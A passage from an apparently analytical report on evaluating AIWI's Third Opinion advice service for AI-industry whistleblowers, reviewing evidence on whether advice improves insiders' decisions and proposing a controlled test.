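The lowest band should include zero, so that nobody can tell whether anyone asked. AIWI would also have to use bands for every row. If it published the exact figures of 24 and 17 and withheld only the third, anyone could subtract 17 from 24 to get 7. Percentages can reveal small numbers too. If AIWI had fewer than ten users in a year and said that exactly a third of them had gone on to a lawyer, readers could work out that it had three, six or nine users.

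If the numbers stayed very low, AIWI could combine several years, as Transparency International Ireland did for 2020 to 2024. This would hide changes between years, but it would be better than publishing nothing. AIWI could also ask its host, Whistleblower-Netzwerk, to check the count as staff add to it, because nobody can audit the total once the conversations are gone.

Publishing anonymized stories would be much riskier. Unger published seven of IEEE's cases after removing or changing names and other identifying details. This may have hidden the engineers from most of the society's 330,000 members, but anyone who worked on the infant respirator would probably have recognized that case. Only five people at Omega knew about the cancelled retest, so AIWI would have to change Ana's story so much that it would no longer really be hers. It could instead publish an invented question like Tom's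 alongside the totals.

Donors and insiders could learn a lot even from these rough bands. "Fewer than 10" would be consistent with how often people use Protect and used the engineers' hotline, and AIWI would then need to find out whether insiders had heard of Third Opinion. "30 to 99" would mean that insiders were using Third Opinion about as readily as accountants used their own service.

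## Does advice lead to better decisions?

Even if Third Opinion received dozens of questions a year, that would show that insiders trusted it, not that its answers helped them. "Better decisions" could mean at least four things:

- fewer false alarms
- fewer serious concerns dropped
- a safer or more effective choice of channel
- less harm to the insider's career and health

Preventing false alarms and retaliation can conflict with getting serious concerns reported. An adviser who told everyone to keep quiet would prevent every false alarm and most retaliation, but every serious concern would also go unreported. Outcomes can also be a misleading measure of decisions, because an insider can make a good decision and still lose her job over it.

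*Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) combines two of these aims, defining whistleblowing as successful if it stops the wrongdoing and is safe for the whistleblower. That definition works for people who are right about the wrongdoing, but for someone like Ana, success might also mean finding out that there is nothing to report.

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether advice improves AI insiders' decisions, and AIWI doesn't appear to have published any results for Third Opinion's users. The nearest evidence comes from other industries and from psychology experiments.

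### A thousand calls to a British advice line

The largest study is *Whistleblowing*, by the charity Public Concern at Work (now called Protect) and the University of Greenwich, which funded it jointly. A member of the charity's staff, trained by a Greenwich researcher, read advisers' notes on 1,000 callers from August 2009 to December 2010 and categorised what had happened to them. The staff member and the researcher each coded the same 90 cases independently to check that they agreed.

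The study can't show whether the advice worked. Most of the notes describe what had happened to callers before they phoned, and few people called back to say how things ended. The charity knew the final outcome for only 62 whistleblowers, of whom 53 were still struggling. It knew what had become of the wrongdoing in 39 cases, and in 21 of those the wrongdoing had stopped. People tend to stay in touch with an advice line while they are in trouble, so these figures probably make outcomes look worse than they were. The study also had no comparison group of people who had raised concerns without calling.

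The study is more useful for showing what an adviser might warn people about. The table gives the results of each attempt to raise a concern. The first row covers callers who said what their employer did about the concern, and the other two cover callers who described how management treated them.

| | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some kind of investigation | 20% | 31% | 52% |
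| Formal reprisal, such as demotion or suspension | 33% | 39% | 50% |
| Dismissal | 24% | 29% | 32% |

So callers who persisted were more likely to get an investigation and more likely to suffer for it. Fewer than 75 callers gave information about a third attempt, and they weren't typical, since people whose first attempt goes well have no reason to make another.

How callers raised a concern also seemed to matter. When they presented it as a personal grievance at the first attempt, half of those who described a response suffered formal reprisals. When they took it to a regulator at the second attempt, 16 percent lost their jobs, compared with 29 percent of all callers at that stage, though formal reprisals short of dismissal were more common. These correlations don't show that the choice of route caused the outcome, because someone who files a grievance, for example, may already be fighting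 with their manager.

Advice could help many whistleblowers, judging by two American studies that Vandekerckhove and Phillips describe. Rothschild and Miethe interviewed more than 200 whistleblowers, who had almost never predicted correctly what would happen to them. Dworkin and Baucus looked at 33 legal cases of employees fired for whistleblowing and found that most of those who reported internally had gone directly to managers involved in the wrongdoing. A competent adviser could prevent that mistake, for example by telling Ana not to start with the director who cancelled the retest.

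A university's submission to REF 2021, Britain's national research assessment, also reports that workers who followed their employer's procedure had better outcomes. The procedure may have helped, or employers with good procedures may treat workers better anyway.

### Does it help to call early?

Advice can only help people decide whether to report a concern if they seek it before reporting. Public Concern at Work classified 51 of 1,000 callers, about 5 percent, as calling before they raised their concern. The true share is probably higher, because the charity also counted attempts that callers only intended to make. Its table of when people called adds up to 1,740 attempts, but callers had actually raised concerns 1,514 times. If the other 226 were all first attempts, about 28 percent of callers, including the original 51, hadn't raised a concern yet.

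Other figures are close to this upper limit. The Scottish Government's *NHSScotland Confidential Alert Line (NCAL) Six Month Review* (2016) found that 6 of 18 callers with public interest concerns had not yet raised them. Public Concern at Work's five-year review (2016) found a share of about 30 percent.

That review contains the most direct claim that early advice works. Protect's *Whistleblowing* (2016) reports that positive outcomes doubled when people sought advice early, but Chambers' *Public Concern at Work publishes whistleblowing review* gives the improvement as only 26 percent. A rise of 26 percentage points, from 26 to 52 percent, would fit both figures, but it would also mean that more than a quarter of all whistleblowers had positive outcomes. According to the same review, only about a fifth did. Perhaps the charity used different definitions or different groups of callers for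 these figures.

Even a real doubling wouldn't show that the advice caused it. Suppose advice has no effect, and that of 100 people who raise a concern, 25 get a good result immediately and another 15 get one after some trouble. People who call before raising a concern will then get a good result 40 percent of the time. The 25 whose concerns went well immediately have no reason to call afterwards, so late callers come from the other 75, of whom only 15, or 20 percent, get a good result. Early callers would therefore get good results twice as often as late callers.

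More recent evaluations mostly don't measure whether advice improved decisions. In Protect's 2025 feedback, 84 percent of respondents found the advice helpful or very helpful and 89 percent better understood their rights and options, though Protect admits that few callers responded. Understanding your options is a benefit, but people can also be grateful for advice that turns out to be wrong. *Whistleblowing commissioned helpline report 2020/21*, from the children's charity NSPCC, lists 110 cases of "advice" and 37 referrals as outcomes. These are things the helpline did, so they don't show whether any child was safer as a result.

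### What people do with advice in experiments

Experiments can separate the effect of advice from the kind of person who asks for it. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to guess the dates of 15 historical events. He then showed them each question again with another student's guess and let them revise their answers. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

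Yaniv measured how much weight the students gave to the advice:

weight of advice = |final guess − first guess| ÷ |adviser's guess − first guess|

A weight of 0 means the student ignored the adviser, and a weight of 1 means the student adopted the adviser's guess. The average weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5.

In Yaniv's sample question, a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and an adviser guesses 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the student is off by 36 years. Giving the advice a weight of 0.27 would move the student's answer to about 1885, which cuts the error by more than half, to 16 years. Averaging the two guesses would have been almost exactly right. Yaniv's overall result was similar. Advice made people more accurate, but they would have gained more by giving it more weight.

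In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people give too little weight to others' opinions. They attribute this to people knowing the reasons for their own view but not the adviser's. They also found that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, so Third Opinion could lose a lot of trust after a few bad answers.

Good advice could fail to help Ana if she gave it too little weight. In the earlier example, a warning from the better expert should have raised her estimate that the concern was serious from 30 to 63 percent. If she moved only 27 percent of the way, her estimate would be 39 percent, just below the 40 percent at which she should escalate, so she would do nothing.

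This is only a rough comparison, because Ana asked for help and chose her experts, while the students got guesses from random classmates. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that how much people discount advice depends on what they already know, how uncertain they are, how expert the adviser seems and what is at stake. An unsure insider who waits weeks for a specialist's opinion will probably take it more seriously than a student takes a classmate's guess about the Suez Canal.

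Ana may also be right to give little weight to a verdict such as "skipping a retest is usually fine", because the expert doesn't know her facts. She has much less reason to discount a standard she can apply to those facts herself. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* suggests that discounting advice may be a sensible habit outside the laboratory, where trusting the wrong person can be harmful. An insider who does so could lose her career.

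Two of Yaniv's other findings probably do apply to insiders. People who knew more about the subject discounted advice more, and everyone gave less weight to advice far from their own opinion. So an insider who is already convinced of a danger may well dismiss an expert who disagrees, even though the disagreement is the most useful thing the expert could offer. Experts could help by explaining their reasons, and insiders could help by writing down beforehand what answer would change their mind.

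### What happened to people who spoke up

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, took a random sample of 30 people from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Whistleblowing hurt the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent. These figures are ranges because the sources didn't settle every case.

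Beri and Baker recorded dozens of details about each case, including the whistleblower's motives and the organization's size, but they don't report whether any whistleblower had sought advice first. They recommend that a future AI whistleblower office include an advice body, arguing that whistleblowers are often under severe stress and that violations of AI rules may be hard to recognize. The argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it by comparing people who had advice with people who didn't.

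Beri and Baker's sample also contains few people like Ana. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers had "complete knowledge" of the wrongdoing, which Beri and Baker define as understanding its general nature and scope. These whistleblowers may have needed help deciding where to report it, but probably not whether there was a problem.

AIWI's collection of 22 cases is closer to the subject. AIWI chose them from more than 70 it had identified and summarized them from public sources. Some of the six named cases ended fairly well. Jack Poulson objected to a Google project that he feared would help authoritarian surveillance, and Google dropped it. Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and harmful pictures. Microsoft changed the product, and he still works there. AIWI reports that all six cases had some effect on the company, but it counts public scrutiny as an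 effect, and a case that attracted none would be hard to find.

AIWI records the support that whistleblowers received, where it is known. Its examples for the named cases are petitions, media attention and collective action by colleagues, most of which normally come after somebody has spoken up. It says it isn't publicly known whether Poulson, Jones or Timnit Gebru, who clashed with Google over research on the risks of language models, had formal legal support. Because AIWI has contacted the named whistleblowers about their summaries, it could also ask them when they first sought advice and from whom.

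Their answers wouldn't show whether advice works. Collections of whistleblowers leave out insiders whom an expert reassured, whether correctly or wrongly, and insiders who followed good advice and got the problem fixed quietly, as Tom did. Even if all 22 whistleblowers had taken advice, nobody could tell whether it had helped them or whether hundreds of others had taken the same kind of advice and dropped serious concerns.

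### How advice could make things worse

The most serious danger is that experts who don't know the inside facts will wrongly reassure someone. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) reports that psychologists have found people become more confident in their final decision after getting advice, whether or not they follow it. An insider who has heard "that's probably normal" may stop looking for evidence. But insiders who get no advice also reassure themselves, or ask friends who know as little as the experts. Threshold questions reduce the danger because the expert gives Ana conditions to check instead of a verdict. If she can't check them, she should treat the question as open.

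Advice also takes time. In Beri and Baker's sample, ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, so a month spent on advice would have made little difference. AI companies can move much faster. One anonymous case in AIWI's collection is about OpenAI cutting safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. Third Opinion would be too slow for a concern that came up during one of those tests, but that isn't a reason to avoid it for less urgent concerns.

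Careful advisers might also talk people out of disclosing. An adviser may feel responsible if a client loses her job, but will probably never hear about any harm that follows if she stays silent. The available statistics are also frightening. Of the whistleblowers who contacted Protect in 2025, 71 percent said they had been victimised, suspended, dismissed or forced to resign. But people mostly call an advice line when they are in trouble, so an honest adviser would explain that the figure exaggerates the risk. Advice can also correct fears that are too strong. In the study by Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, of the callers who feared a particular response to their first attempt to raise a concern, 66 percent feared dismissal, but only 24 percent of those who described an actual response had lost their jobs.

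Sympathetic advisers could instead encourage people to disclose too readily. *Trust is a two-way street* (2025) suggests that people may be more willing to follow advisers who show trust in them, even though that trust has little to do with whether the advice is accurate. An adviser who tells Ana that she is brave and should trust her instincts may therefore influence her more than one who asks how she knows the filter doesn't work. Third Opinion's experts have less opportunity to influence her this way, since they answer in writing and don't know her. AIWI's staff talk to her and work for an organization that supports whistleblowers, so they should leave the judgment to the experts. Asking experts with different leanings would also help.

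It is unclear whether caution or sympathy has the larger effect, and both could occur in the same service. A lawyer might discourage someone with a serious concern while a friendly expert encourages someone with a minor one. Counting how many users went on to disclose wouldn't reveal this, because the two mistakes would cancel out.

Finally, asking for advice can create evidence that the insider knew about a problem. Suppose Kestrel causes serious damage after its release and somebody sues Omega. If a court obtained Ana's question and linked it to her, the question would suggest that she had been worried before the release. This risk is small for most witnesses, because people generally have no legal duty to report everything that worries them at work, and Omega's own records would already show that Ana had seen the test results. The question might even help her by showing that she had tried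 to find out what to do.

The risk is much greater for insiders who took part in the conduct or had a duty to stop it. Such insiders aren't rare. In the British study, 78 of 975 callers admitted contributing to the wrongdoing, and between 20 and 33 percent of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers were complicit. If Ana had signed a document saying that Kestrel had passed its tests, she should talk to a lawyer before writing to an expert, even with a general question.

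### A test of Third Opinion's method

AIWI or a university could find out fairly cheaply whether anonymized questions lead to better decisions, without involving a single real insider.

The researchers would first write 20 pairs of invented cases. Both cases in a pair would lead to the same anonymized question, but only one would be serious. For example, in one version of Ana's case, nothing would stop Kestrel's malware from reaching users, while in the other, a well-tested filter would catch nearly all of it. A panel of specialists would read the full files and decide which cases were serious, and the researchers would drop any pair the panel couldn't agree on.

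Some experts would then judge the cases from the full files, without knowing the panel's decision. Others would see only the anonymized questions and answer them as they would for Third Opinion.

The researchers would also recruit machine-learning engineers who don't work at AI labs to play the insiders. Each would read the full file for one case, say how likely it was to be serious and choose what to do, such as staying silent, asking inside the company, seeing a lawyer or going to a regulator. Half of them, chosen at random, would also get the experts' answers to the anonymized question. If people judged 60 percent of cases correctly without advice and 75 percent with it, the researchers would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

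The pairs matter because an expert who sees only the question has to give the same answer for both cases, and so would be right only half the time. Testing these experts' verdicts would make Third Opinion look useless, even if insiders could find the answer in the file once an expert told them what to look for. Comparing the advised engineers with the experts who judged the full files would show how much accuracy is lost to anonymity. If those experts were right 90 percent of the time and the advised engineers only 65 percent, insiders would have good reason to find a lawyer who could bring in an expert safely.

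Three results would count against Third Opinion:

- The advised engineers are no better at telling serious cases from minor ones than the engineers who decided alone.
- They drop more of the serious cases. This would be a bad sign even if they made fewer mistakes overall, because a dropped danger can do much more harm than a false alarm. The researchers should decide before the test how many avoided false alarms would make up for one dropped danger.
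- They become more confident without becoming more accurate.

A good result would show only that the answers contain information people can use. The engineers wouldn't be afraid of losing their jobs and would have all the important facts, while a real insider may have to find out discreetly whether a filter exists. AIWI could learn a little about real users by asking them, before and after they read their answers, how likely they think it is that their concern is serious and what they plan to do. Answering would be optional. Collecting enough replies to be useful would probably take years, and AIWI would still not know which users were right.
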